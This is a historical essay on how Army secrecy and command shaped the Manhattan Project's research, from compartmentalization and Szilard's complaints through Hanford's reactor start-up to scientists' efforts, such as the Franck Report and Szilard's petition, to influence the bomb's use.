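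The scientists used their control of internal security to set up a laboratory that ran partly like a university. The governing board consisted mainly of division heads. Oppenheimer meant it to advise him, but it gradually came to make policy. Group leaders met separately to exchange information. By June 1943, anyone could read a document if it would help them work more effectively or keep secrets more easily, and there were no formal rules about conversation.

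At Bethe's suggestion, the laboratory also started a weekly colloquium in May 1943, run by Edward Teller. A scientist reported on progress for about an hour, and the audience then asked questions and proposed ideas. Bethe later recalled that a problem raised at one of the laboratory's meetings would often intrigue someone from a different branch, who would find an unexpected solution. John Manley, one of Oppenheimer's main assistants, guessed in the Nuclear Museum's *John Manley's Interview* (1965) that about 400 people attended. He said that small meetings of division leaders decided policy, while the colloquium was meant to keep people informed.

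Groves considered the meetings a major security hazard because anyone who attended regularly could put together a picture of the whole bomb. Oppenheimer answered that people would guard secrets better if they understood why secrecy mattered, and that the meetings were good for morale. As a compromise, scientists could attend but technicians could not, and nobody could discuss production schedules or engineering details from the Met Lab or Oak Ridge. The Department of Energy notes that Los Alamos vitally needed some of this information.

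Groves's fear of spies was justified. Two scientists at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, separately passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union. But both were cleared staff members, so excluding technicians would not have stopped them.

Oppenheimer also protected the scientists in smaller disputes. Robert Wilson, who was installing a particle accelerator, told an Army officer that the power wires were too thin. The officer refused to redo them, so Oppenheimer had to write to Groves. The officer eventually ended up in the South Pacific, according to the Nuclear Museum's *University Partners* (2014). Manley called Oppenheimer "a pretty good barrier" between Groves and the staff, and thought Groves left the science entirely to Oppenheimer. That is probably too strong, because Groves telephoned constantly, visited very often and attended key meetings. But most of the quarrels Manley remembered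 were about housing, shops and the Army's management of the town.

### What stayed under Army control

Outside the laboratory, the scientists lived on an Army post. From December 1943 censors read all personal mail, and security officers monitored some long-distance calls. Many scientists had asked for official censorship because they suspected that somebody was already opening their letters in secret. Until the autumn of 1944 residents could leave the immediate area only in an emergency. To visit another laboratory, a scientist needed Oppenheimer's permission and clearance from the security office.

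Oppenheimer's own movements were restricted too. In a July 1943 letter, published as *Oppenheimer's Travel Guidance*, Groves asked him to stop flying, to avoid driving himself more than a few miles, and to have protection on lonely roads. Groves acknowledged that this might be burdensome.

The officials above Oppenheimer also decided what the laboratory was for. At a meeting in early May 1943, the Military Policy Committee heard the reasons given for Condon's resignation and agreed that a naval officer, William Parsons, was the best engineer for Los Alamos. He soon became head of its ordnance division. The committee also discussed where to use the first bomb, and those present generally favoured a Japanese fleet in the harbour of Truk, in the Pacific. They were Bush, Conant, Groves, Styer and Purnell. Nobody from Los Alamos attended the meeting.

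## Did military secrecy and command slow the research or speed it?

Scientists secured free discussion at Los Alamos, but elsewhere in the Manhattan Project the Army strictly enforced compartmentalization. Under the Manhattan District's regulations, which the National Counterintelligence Center quotes, managers were to organize employees into small teams that did not inspect or discuss one another's work.

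The OSRD had applied compartmentalization mainly to research, and the Army extended it to almost everything. Managers broke up plant blueprints so that nobody could work out what the whole plant was for. They had equipment made in one place and assembled in another, and they split orders for raw materials among several suppliers. According to the Nuclear Museum, construction workers and low-level engineers generally wore red or blue badges, while top scientists wore white ones and generally knew that the goal was an atomic bomb.

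Laboratories exchanged findings under written agreements, such as the one Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer drew up in June 1943 for the Met Lab and Los Alamos. It named the people who could exchange information and ruled out some subjects, including production reactors and timetables. Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to go to Chicago for the most sensitive matters. Scientists needed special permission from the district engineer or Groves for anything the agreement did not cover.

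The project's leaders wanted secrecy to keep Germany and Japan from learning of the American work, to avoid spurring the Germans to speed up their own, and to surprise the enemy with the weapon. Groves gave two more reasons. He testified in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking charge he saw Russia as the enemy, and that he ran the project on that basis. In his memoir he claimed that compartmentalization made the work more efficient because it made people "stick to their knitting".

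The scientists disputed the idea that they worked better when they knew less, though few objected to keeping secrets from Germany, which they had started doing themselves in 1939. Condon resigned over the restrictions on what they could know. In December 1942, Compton suggested freeing more "responsible persons" from the restrictions, and Richard Tolman, Groves's adviser, worried that the rules for Chicago and Los Alamos might prove too strict. Szilard made the most detailed case against the restrictions.

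### Szilard's case

On 28 February 1944 Szilard wrote out what he wanted to tell Bush. He accepted that directives had to govern most of the work, but wanted 10 to 20 percent of the scientific staff left free to pursue what they thought essential. He also wanted a permanent board of experts that scientists could take their views to. In his account, the competent scientists often saw at once that a decision was a mistake but had no way to record their collective opinion, and officials then took four to eight months to reach the same conclusion.

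Szilard's most serious example concerned the size of the bomb. The NDRC's rules had kept Urey from talking freely with him and Fermi since the autumn of 1940, and the contracts of that November specified that the two men were not to learn about the centrifuge work, which the Navy supported. As a result, Szilard wrote, they did not realize that a bomb made from separated uranium-235 would be light. British physicists, who could discuss both halves of the problem with one another, did realize this, and their government told the Americans in mid-1941. After the war Szilard testified to Congress that "we could have had it eighteen months earlier".

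The Army had nothing to do with this loss, which began two years before Groves arrived. The barriers explain only part of it. In 1939 Szilard and Zinn had measured how readily uranium-235 splits, and no rule then prevented them from telling Urey. Szilard admitted that after November 1940 he was too discouraged to write the measurement up. His figure of eighteen months is also hard to derive, because less than a year passed between the new barriers and the British report. It could be right if an earlier calculation would also have brought serious money sooner, which is plausible given how quickly Bush acted on the British findings.

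Szilard listed other losses from compartmentalization, all caused by restrictions that began under the civilian agencies. In January 1942 officials told him and Fermi to stop talking to Edward Teller, who lacked clearance. Szilard thought this delayed theoretical work on how to set off a bomb, and meant that scientists realized six months late how pure the plutonium had to be. At Westinghouse, the men who understood the purpose of the centrifuge could not explain it to colleagues whose help they needed, and its development fell behind.

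A dispute over materials also slowed the research. Bush's reorganization of late 1941 left Compton without authority to buy the uranium and graphite for his own reactor. Scientists at a meeting under Compton unanimously thought this might wreck the project, but nobody recorded their opinion or sent it to Bush. By the following summer the shortage of uranium metal was desperate. On 3 September, Szilard (1942) told Compton that the existing electrical equipment could not handle more than 125 pounds a day. He added that he had "slightly over-stepped the limits" of his authority by asking the Brush Beryllium Company to try another process, which uses magnesium to extract the metal. Frank Spedding, a college professor, developed this process, and soon his laboratory was making two tons of metal a day.

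Szilard said he could have tried magnesium in 1941 if he had known that Urey's project had the necessary uranium compound. This is one of his better examples because he could name the fact he was missing and the process that worked once he learned it.

### Stone & Webster and the Army's first mistake

The Army was to blame for choosing the engineering firm Stone & Webster to build the plutonium plants. Colonel Marshall selected it in the summer of 1942 and, as far as the Chicago scientists could tell, bypassed Compton. Almost all of them thought the firm lacked suitable engineers, but by Szilard's count it took four months for anyone to recognize this officially.

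Those four months resulted only partly from ignoring scientists. Compton wrote to Szilard on 22 October that he and his chief engineer, Thomas Moore, had approached Standard Oil of New Jersey, DuPont, Westinghouse and General Electric, and that none had a suitable group available. Groves also opposed bringing in more companies at that stage. But he soon came to share the scientists' view of Stone & Webster and persuaded DuPont, a chemical company with its own design and construction staff, to take over. DuPont accepted a fee of one dollar, with the government covering its costs and losses.

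Groves was more decisive than his predecessor, Marshall. Earlier that summer Marshall had delayed buying the Tennessee site for further study, while scientists pressed to buy it immediately, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Begins* (2014). The Army therefore slowed the project under Marshall and sped it up under Groves within a few months, with much the same secrecy rules.

### How the water-cooled reactor survived

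A reactor that makes plutonium in quantity produces a lot of heat, and the Chicago laboratory considered three coolants to remove it. Moore's engineers favoured helium gas, which needed a new kind of compressor. Eugene Wigner's group favoured water, which is easier to pump but absorbs neutrons and can corrode the metal around the fuel. Szilard favoured liquid bismuth.

Szilard wrote that in September 1942 the scientists received a directive, from someone he did not name, to develop only cooling systems that could yield usable quantities of plutonium by the spring of 1944. The directive was based on the assumption that helium cooling would meet the deadline. Wigner kept working on water cooling with one engineer, although the council that supervised engineering at Chicago did not invite him to its weekly meetings. When a large group of DuPont engineers visited in early November, they heard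 about helium in great detail, spent half an hour on the alternatives, and ranked water fourth.

In January 1943 Wigner submitted a detailed water-cooled design. By then DuPont had discovered the difficulties with helium, which Szilard said the Chicago scientists had long known about. It switched to water on 16 February. Szilard concluded that Wigner's design would not have existed if people had obeyed the directive.

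He was probably right that the directive was too narrow, but he left out one reason for the change. On 2 December 1942 Fermi's group at Chicago had started the world's first reactor, which sustained a chain reaction more easily than expected. A production reactor could therefore lose some neutrons to water and still run. DuPont's engineers did not have that result when they ranked the designs in November. Groves had also told Compton to pursue more than one design if necessary.

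Szilard complained that his own bismuth system never had any official support. He didn't get an engineering team or an industrial partner, but Compton, his laboratory director, did encourage the work. In a letter of 22 October, a month after the directive, Compton asked him to sponsor the bismuth design, offered him help from other physicists, and hoped to relieve him of other duties so that he could concentrate on it.

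In the same letter, Compton explained that engineers would be responsible for designing the reactors because they knew the construction problems and needed full responsibility for their own work if it was to progress. Each design would still have a physicist as sponsor, and Compton's approval would depend on a committee of referees under Fermi. The scientists lost much of that role when DuPont took over.

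### What DuPont did with the design

DuPont declined an offer to send Fermi to its headquarters in Wilmington, Delaware, and a similar offer from Wigner's whole group. The Chicago scientists could see the blueprints but could not tell from them whether everything would work. Szilard called the arrangement a "question-answer game". If DuPont asked only for a safe distance between reactors, the physicists would make the most pessimistic assumptions and say ten miles. If it had asked them to weigh safety against the extra roads, railways and time, he thought they would have given a very different answer. He blamed this on the lack of a joint staff, so the problem would have remained even without secrecy rules.

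According to Szilard, DuPont spent four months on changes to Wigner's design and then withdrew most of them. Wigner later estimated the total delay caused by DuPont at four months. He offered to resign if he had to keep working with the company, and Compton told him that his antagonism rested on "beliefs which I know to be false". In August 1943 Groves had a committee hear the complaints and the case for a heavy-water reactor. The committee praised DuPont's work but recommended a different contractor for heavy water as insurance. Groves approved only a small experimental reactor.

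Szilard also blamed the S-1 Executive Committee for moving an experimental reactor from Chicago to Tennessee, which he estimated delayed the work by five months. Crawford Greenewalt, who managed DuPont's work with the laboratory, expected a delay of about two months. DuPont backed the move in January 1943 for safety reasons. About 8,750 people lived within five miles of the Chicago site, and the physicist John Wheeler calculated that an accident that vaporized the fuel could spread lethal radiation that far.

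The production reactors at Hanford, Washington, were built on a tight schedule. Men from DuPont and an Army officer picked the site in about two weeks. The Hanford Site's *B Reactor* dates the start of construction on the first reactor to October 1943 and the loading of fuel to 13 September 1944. The loading came later than the June 1944 start that Szilard had expected, but less than a year after construction began. Nobody had built a reactor this large before. It was designed for 250,000 kilowatts, compared with 1,000 for the experimental reactor in Tennessee.

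### The extra tubes

Hanford's first reactor, B, was a block of graphite with horizontal aluminium tubes that held uranium fuel, with cooling water flowing around the fuel. It had 2,004 tubes (Department of Energy, 2020). Roger Rohrbacher, who worked at Hanford, repeated a story in the Nuclear Museum's *The Control Room* that Fermi had thought 1,500 would be enough. By that count, DuPont provided 504 more tubes than the physicists wanted, or about a third more. Some scientists complained of the company's "excessive caution", according to *The Manhattan Project*.

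The reactor started on 26 September 1944. It ran steadily at 200 kilowatts, but when operators raised the power to 9,000 kilowatts, the reaction weakened and stopped, and could start again only after some hours. Greenewalt plotted the behaviour and saw the pattern of radioactive decay. Wheeler proposed that fission was producing radioactive iodine, which turned into xenon-135, and Fermi's calculations confirmed his explanation.

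Xenon-135 absorbs neutrons extremely well, and at higher power it absorbed more than the chain reaction could spare. After the shutdown the xenon decayed, with a half-life of about nine hours, and there were again enough neutrons for the reaction. The operators could not prevent xenon from forming, but they could add fuel until the reactor produced enough neutrons to make up for those the xenon absorbed.

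On 3 October, operators had fuel in 1,003 tubes and ran the reactor at between 10,000 and 15,000 kilowatts. By the end of November they had reached 124,000 kilowatts with at most about 1,600 tubes, because about 400 still lacked water fittings. Workers fitted out the rest in December, and on 4 February 1945 the reactor reached its design power of 250,000 kilowatts with 2,002 tubes loaded. Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford reactor start-up* gives a similar figure of about 1,950 tubes for steady operation.

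On these numbers, a reactor with 1,500 tubes would probably have reached only about half its intended power, and so would the two others DuPont was building to the same design. This would have mattered a great deal because by the summer of 1945 Hanford had delivered barely enough plutonium for the July test and the Nagasaki bomb. Greenewalt later said of the extra capacity, "That was the thing that saved us" (Los Alamos Daily Post, *How B Reactor Worked And Its Mysterious Failure*).

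The same article credits Wheeler with warning that fission products might poison the reaction, and the DuPont engineer George Graves with insisting on the extra room. So a physicist's foresight, as well as an engineer's caution, saved the reactor. DuPont's habit of building in spare capacity had nothing to do with secrecy. The Army's contribution was to hire a firm with that habit and let it overrule the laboratory.

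Szilard and his colleagues had urged DuPont to build a water-cooled pilot reactor of 10,000 or 20,000 kilowatts first, which was a better plan than the usual account suggests. Hanford's B reactor failed at 9,000 kilowatts, so the pilot reactor would very probably have revealed the xenon problem. The experimental reactor in Tennessee did not reveal it because temperature changes masked the effect. But a pilot reactor would have taken people and materials from Hanford in 1943, and DuPont's spare tubes dealt with the problem without anyone having to identify it in advance.

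Szilard's forecasts were too pessimistic. In February 1944 he gave the Hanford reactors "hardly more than a fifty-fifty chance" of running for a reasonable time, and he gave the uranium diffusion plant no better odds. All three reactors reached full power, and the diffusion plant worked too.

### The case for Groves as an organizer

The historian Stanley Goldberg thought that most books on the project gave the scientists too much credit. In *Groves and the Scientists* (1995), he argued that Groves understood their work as crucial but as only one of many critical parts of the project. Spending figures from Hewlett and Anderson's official history support Goldberg's view. The plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford accounted for more than four fifths of the spending up to the end of 1945, and Los Alamos for about 4 percent.

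The plants also largely determined when a bomb would be ready, since Los Alamos could not finish a weapon without material from them. A general who could get steel, copper and labour ahead of other war projects could therefore save more time than most physicists. *Who Was the Man Behind the Manhattan Project?* (Isenstein, 1995) retells Goldberg's story of how Groves demanded the highest priority rating from Donald Nelson, who was in charge of wartime priorities. Nelson laughed and began to walk away. Groves said he would have to tell the President that Nelson did not think the project was the most important of the war, and Nelson gave him the rating.

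Goldberg also admired how Groves divided a huge task into manageable pieces and put them together again. This is a good argument for central command but not for compartmentalization, because a manager can give each team its own part of a job without forbidding the teams to talk. There is much less evidence for Groves's claim that silence itself made people efficient, and he made an exception to compartmentalization at Los Alamos, where the design work was hardest.

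Secrecy also affected how hard people worked. Szilard wrote that you could once have plotted morale at Chicago by counting the lights on after dinner in Eckhart Hall, where the scientists had their offices, but "At present the lights are out". Szilard was himself unhappy, and by 1944 the laboratory had finished much of its urgent work. But the project also lost work in ways that a construction schedule would not show. Wigner withdrew for about six months in 1940, after Briggs dissolved the advisory group, and Szilard said Teller was too shaken by his treatment in 1942 to pursue the theory of the bomb alone.

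### Did the secrecy work?

Secrecy seems to have worked against Germany and Japan. Early in 1944 the Military Policy Committee reported that it had discovered no Axis espionage against the project, though there had been "suspicious indications". Investigators also found no confirmed sabotage by enemy agents. It is hard to say how much compartmentalization contributed, since the project also had guards, censors and background checks, and Germany may have made little effort to spy on the project or sabotage it.

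The Soviet Union obtained information from several laboratories. By early 1943 Communist sympathizers at Lawrence's laboratory in Berkeley were passing information to the Soviet consulate in San Francisco. The Army drafted some of the suspects and posted them where they could do no harm. In 1944 a Soviet agent trained as an engineer obtained considerable technical information from Met Lab employees before the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) learned of him.

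The most valuable leaks came from Los Alamos, and counterintelligence officers did not detect them until after the war. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who came with the British team, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Theodore Hall, an American physicist who joined the laboratory as a teenager, separately told the Soviets about implosion, the use of explosives to crush the bomb's plutonium core. David Greenglass, an Army sergeant who worked as a machinist, passed on sketches and descriptions of parts through his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg.

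The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, using a design closely based on the one dropped on Nagasaki. The common estimate is that espionage saved it one to two years. The Soviet Union still had to obtain uranium and build reactors, which limited how much time the stolen designs could save.

The worst leaks came from the laboratory where Groves had allowed the most discussion, and stricter rules would probably have reduced what Hall and Fuchs learned outside their own work. But Fuchs worked on implosion, so he needed to know much of what he gave away, and Greenglass was a soldier in a workshop. Information also leaked from Berkeley and Chicago, despite their tighter rules. Szilard had misjudged the danger even more than Groves, claiming in his notes for Bush that no scientist in history had betrayed the government he worked for in wartime.

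### The general's case against Szilard

Groves suspected the wrong scientist, Szilard. In October 1942, within weeks of taking command, he drafted a letter to the Attorney General that called Szilard an "enemy alien" and suggested interning him for the rest of the war. The term had some legal basis, because Szilard was not yet an American citizen and his native Hungary was at war with the United States. The Department of Energy says that only a hasty telegram from Compton stopped Groves from sending the letter.

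Groves kept Szilard under surveillance instead. When security officials recommended ending it in June 1943, Groves answered that the investigation should go on "despite the barrenness of the results", because a single letter or telephone call every three months would be enough to pass on vital information. By this reasoning, an investigation that found nothing could never clear anyone. The surveillance continued throughout the war.

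A month later Groves ordered the opposite for Oppenheimer, directing that he receive clearance whatever his file contained because he was "absolutely essential to the project". Army counterintelligence had reported that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the Communist Party. Groves said speed was paramount in every security decision, and he could accept a risk in someone he needed. He didn't think he needed Szilard, who had spent years criticizing the project's administrators. In an interview for Voices of the Manhattan Project, Groves recalled that he would smooth things over with Wigner and then hear that Szilard had visited Wigner's office and upset him again within minutes.

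The same officer judged both Szilard's dissent and his supposed risk to security, though they were separate matters. Any scientist who knew about the surveillance had a reason to complain less. Szilard kept complaining, and in 1945 he organized a petition against using the bomb on Japan without warning.

### Could the project have gone faster?

No one ran the same project with open discussion and scientists in charge, so there is no direct comparison. Los Alamos had freer discussion than the other laboratories, but it also had a different task and an unusually strong staff. The British physicists who worked out that a bomb could be small were free to talk, but they only had to make a calculation, without building factories.

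Szilard's lost months also cannot simply be added together, because several lines of work went on at once, and a delay to one postponed the bomb only if the others had to wait for it. The experimental reactor in Tennessee may have started five months late, but Roger Williams of DuPont insisted that his company had designed and built Hanford without major guidance from it. That delay mainly affected the supply of early plutonium samples. The choice of Stone & Webster is more likely to have postponed the bomb, because Hanford could not begin until a capable firm had the contract.

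Civilian administrators may have caused the longest delay, before the Army arrived. If Szilard was right that they set the work back eighteen months, the first bomb could have been ready in early 1944, when Germany was still fighting.

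## Could the scientists influence how the bomb was used?

Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, about ten weeks before the first atomic test. That ended the fear of a German bomb and left Japan as the only enemy against which the US could use its own. The nuclear scientists had no vote on whether to use it, because in October 1941 Roosevelt had reserved atomic policy for six people. Ord adds that Bush then told the scientists not even to discuss policy, partly to silence Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton. Several scientists tried to influence the decision anyway, and in 1945 the government asked four others for advice, including Lawrence and Compton.

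### Bohr's plan to tell the Russians

Niels Bohr got closer to the top decision-makers than any other scientist. He expected an arms race after the war and wanted to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before it was used, so that the Soviets would become partners in controlling it. In 1944 Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, arranged for him to see Roosevelt. According to *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002), Roosevelt listened sympathetically and wanted to know what Churchill thought. Churchill angrily rejected the idea when Bohr met him in London.

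Roosevelt sided with Churchill. In September 1944 the two men met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, and agreed on a short note, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944). "Tube Alloys" was the British code name for the bomb project. They rejected the suggestion of telling the world about the project with a view to international control, and thought they might "perhaps, after mature consideration" use a bomb against the Japanese. They also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities. Stimson belonged to the Top Policy Group, but he later had to ask the British for a copy of the agreement. Churchill enclosed a photograph of it with *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

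Roosevelt and Churchill had both heard the argument from Bohr and rejected it, so the Army did not cause this failure. Bush discussed Bohr with Groves on 23 September and wrote in his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* that neither of them saw much danger of Bohr being indiscreet.

Ord thinks Roosevelt and Churchill had little to lose by accepting the plan, because Soviet spies were already getting the technology. But they didn't know how much the spies had obtained, and Ord is unsure whether the plan was a good idea given what the two leaders knew. Einstein suggested bypassing the governments and informing leading scientists in the key countries. Bohr refused because he thought they should keep to the wartime security rules.

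### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, left Los Alamos in 1944 after learning that Germany was not developing a bomb. According to Kirstein's *False Dissenters* (2001), he faced arrest if he discussed his objections, so he said he was leaving to rejoin his family in Europe. Because he had to hide his reason, his departure could not persuade anyone else. Kirstein calls it a solitary act of protest, and Byers found that few others at the laboratory questioned whether to continue. Richard Feynman, also at Los Alamos, said much later that in the rush he had forgotten to think about why he joined.

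On 27 March 1945 the undersecretary of war asked Groves whether anyone was "flinching" from using the bomb. Groves had heard no rumours of it, and said that flinching would make a "complete mess" of everything, including the reputations of everyone who had authorized the work. They agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race for the bomb but not the need to go ahead.

### Szilard goes to the White House

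Szilard initially supported using the bomb. According to the Department of Energy, he urged Bush in January 1944 to speed up the work because he thought the public would not understand the bomb's power, or accept the sacrifices peace required, unless it was used in the war. By March 1945 he had changed his mind, and he wrote a memorandum to Roosevelt that warned of an arms race with Russia and suggested delaying the bomb's use. He also asked for a cabinet-level committee through which scientists could give the government their views.

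Einstein wrote Szilard a letter of introduction, although Szilard could not tell him what the memorandum was about because of secrecy. Eleanor Roosevelt gave Szilard an appointment for 8 May. He then showed the memorandum to Compton, expecting a scolding for going outside the proper channels, but Compton said he hoped the President would read it. Szilard recalled that he had been back in his office for less than five minutes when Compton's assistant came in and said Roosevelt had died.

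Szilard knew nobody who could reach Harry Truman, the new President, so he looked for a colleague from Kansas City, where Truman had his political base. Three days later he had an appointment at the White House. Truman's appointments secretary read the memorandum and sent him to James Byrnes, a former official living in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Szilard took along Harold Urey and Walter Bartky, the associate director of the Met Lab. They didn't know that Truman was about to make Byrnes secretary of state.

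At the meeting, in late May, Szilard argued that using the bomb might start an arms race that would destroy both America and Russia. Byrnes answered that, according to Groves, Russia had no uranium. Szilard said that a country so large almost certainly had low-grade ore, which would be good enough. Byrnes also asked how the government would get money from Congress for atomic research if it had nothing to show for the $2 billion already spent. He thought, too, that Russia might be easier to manage in eastern Europe if it were impressed by American military power. Szilard was "completely flabbergasted" by the idea that rattling the bomb would have that effect.

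Ord calls the argument about Congress a terrible reason for dropping a bomb. Szilard came to think that Byrnes had a point about secrecy, though not about bombing cities. He decided that governments form a policy only under pressure, and that a bomb nobody knew about would have put no pressure on them.

Groves had given Byrnes bad information about uranium, but he had not prevented the meeting. When he learned of it, he summoned Bartky and complained that Szilard had endangered secrecy by showing classified papers to a man who was not used to looking after them.

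### The scientists who were heard

Byrnes was also Truman's representative on the Interim Committee, which Stimson had set up in early May to advise on atomic energy. Byers explains that Stimson called it "interim" because he had created it without telling Congress. Stimson chaired it, and its members included Bush, Conant and MIT's president, Karl Compton, who was Arthur Compton's brother. A Scientific Panel of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton advised the committee. All but Fermi directed laboratories that were building the bomb or making its materials.

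The panel attended the committee's meeting on 31 May. Oppenheimer proposed that countries freely share information on peaceful uses of atomic energy. General Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, was open to this and suggested inviting two Soviet scientists to watch the first test, according to the Nuclear Museum. But Compton remembered that using the bomb seemed "a foregone conclusion".

The next day the committee heard from executives of four of the project's industrial contractors, listed in *The Manhattan Project*. Byrnes then recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, and the committee agreed. Its minutes, which Kirstein quotes, describe the target as "a war plant surrounded by workers' homes". Historians believe Byrnes saw Truman later that day and that Truman made his decision then. Stimson briefed Truman on 6 June, before the Chicago scientists had finished their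 report.

### The Franck Report

On 2 June, Arthur Compton told the Met Lab's senior staff about the Interim Committee. The Department of Energy says he briefed them on its conclusions and they decided to write a second opinion, but Byers thinks he did not tell them the committee would advise using the bomb immediately. Szilard says Compton set up the group that wrote the second opinion to calm the uproar over the visit to Byrnes. James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Germany, chaired the group, and Szilard was one of its seven members.

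*The Franck Report* of 11 June (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) is mostly about the years after the war. It argued that secrecy could not protect the United States for long, since scientists everywhere knew the basic facts. Russia could probably retrace the American work within a few years and almost certainly had uranium. The report argued that a larger stockpile would not make the country safe either, because an enemy who feared losing an arms race would be tempted to strike first, and American industry and population were concentrated in a few big cities. It concluded that the only real protection, short of dispersing people and industry across the country, was an international agreement with inspections.

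Such an agreement needed trust, and the group thought few countries would trust the United States if it suddenly used a secretly developed bomb on Japan. They therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of all the United Nations (the wartime alliance). The United States could still use it against Japan afterwards if the allies and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum.

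They also argued that if no agreement could be reached, even a demonstration might be a mistake, because it would start the arms race early. By waiting, America could build a large stockpile while other countries were still guessing whether a bomb would work.

The Franck Report predicted that other nations would overcome the American head start in three or four years, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later. The report was less convincing in doubting that the first bombs would break Japan's will to resist, since Japan announced its surrender six days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Historians still argue over how much the bombs contributed, because the Soviet Union had also just declared war on Japan.

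Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the Nuclear Museum, an aide untruthfully told him that Stimson was away. Compton left the report with a covering memorandum, objecting that delay would prolong the war and cause more deaths. He assured Stimson that the Scientific Panel would consider the matter within days. George Harrison, Stimson's deputy on the committee, told Stimson of the report on 26 June but described it as opposing any use of the bomb at that time. Stimson therefore knew of the report, but it is doubtful that he read it.

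An Army censor inked out one sentence of the report and altered others. The group had asked that the decision "not be left to military tacticians alone", and the censor softened this to a phrase about considerations of military tactics. But civilians handled the report on its way to Stimson, and the scientist who ran the group's laboratory wrote the most damaging summary of it.

### The panel's answer

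The Scientific Panel replied on 16 June, five days after the date on the Franck Report. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) reported that their fellow scientists were divided. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration, and others wanted the military use most likely to bring surrender. The panel was closer to the second group. It could propose no demonstration "likely to bring an end to the war" and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

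The panel answered a different question from the one the Franck Report raised. Franck's group wanted a demonstration mainly to make a postwar agreement possible, whether or not it made Japan surrender. The panel mentioned the fear that using the bomb would weaken America in later negotiations, but replied only with the opposite view, that immediate use would improve international prospects.

The panel, four nuclear scientists whom the government had asked for advice, ended by saying that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in solving the political, social and military problems of atomic power. This was an odd conclusion to a page of advice on those problems, and it in effect told the government that it had no particular reason to listen to scientists about them.

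The panel's first recommendation was to tell Russia, France and China about the work before using the bomb, and to invite suggestions on how to cooperate. This was a small part of what Bohr had wanted. At the Potsdam conference in July, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force. The government followed the panel's advice where it supported a decision already made, and largely ignored the rest.

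Ralph Bard, the undersecretary of the Navy, was a full member of the Interim Committee, but his advice did not change the plan either. On 27 June he wrote in favour of warning Japan, opening talks and offering to let the emperor stay. He suggested a delay of only two or three days.

### What the Chicago scientists wanted

In July Compton had Farrington Daniels, the director of the Met Lab, poll its scientists. They each read five options and put the number of their choice in an envelope, all in one afternoon. About two thirds of the eligible staff voted. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported these totals:

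| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the most effective military way to bring prompt surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
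| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the work as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Compton told Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who ran the Manhattan District under Groves, that the most popular option matched his own preference. Kirstein points out that the option's phrase "military demonstration" could mean a limited strike on a military target, but that people often used it as a euphemism for bombing military and civilian targets alike. If voters understood it the first way, 85 percent wanted something milder than what happened at Hiroshima. If they understood it the second way, 61 percent accepted that kind of attack. Either way, few wanted to rule out the bomb altogether, since 87 percent chose an option that allowed its full use in the end.

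### Where the petition went

By July Szilard no longer expected to change the decision. In *Szilard petition, cover letter*, dated 4 July, Szilard (1945) told colleagues that it mattered for scientists to go on record against the bomb on moral grounds, however small their chance of influencing events. He compared their position with that of Germans who had not protested against Nazi crimes, and who would have risked much more by speaking out.

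The first version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war" and drew 59 signatures. Szilard recalled that the laboratory's leading physicists signed but hardly any chemists did. The chemists told him that the only question was whether using the bomb would save more lives than continuing the war without it.

Szilard softened his petition to win more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (17 July 1945), had 70 signatures, including his own and Wigner's. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, it asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding.

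Eighteen scientists at Oak Ridge asked for a warning about the bomb itself in an amended petition. Szilard had not asked for one, although Ord writes as if he had. Two other Oak Ridge scientists circulated a counterpetition, accusing Szilard of endangering security and claiming to speak for people with children fighting in the Pacific. Military authorities then stopped the petition from circulating at Oak Ridge because it implied that a usable bomb existed, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

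Szilard relied on Edward Teller to circulate the petition at Los Alamos. In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (1945), Teller wrote that no amount of "protesting or fiddling with politics will save our souls", and that he had decided to do nothing. He later said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of circulating the petition by arguing that scientists had no business applying political pressure. Oppenheimer had signed the panel's advice on using the bomb a few weeks earlier.

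Franck and several others would sign only if the petition went through official channels. Szilard feared that somebody would file it away until the war was over, but he gave in. On 19 July he handed it to Compton, with the signed copy in a separate envelope for the President's staff to open. Compton sent it to Nichols on 24 July and urged speed. Nichols had a courier take it to Groves the next day. Groves kept it for a week before delivering it to Stimson's office on 1 August.

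The petition went no further. R. Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, wrote in 1946 that the proper authorities had already settled the question, and that sending the petition on would have served "no useful purpose", particularly with the President abroad. Ord says the petition went through Byrnes, who opposed it, but Ord seems to have confused it with the memorandum Szilard showed Byrnes in May. The Nuclear Museum says Stimson was still in Europe when the petition arrived, while Kirstein, who worked from the archive files, says he had already returned from Potsdam.

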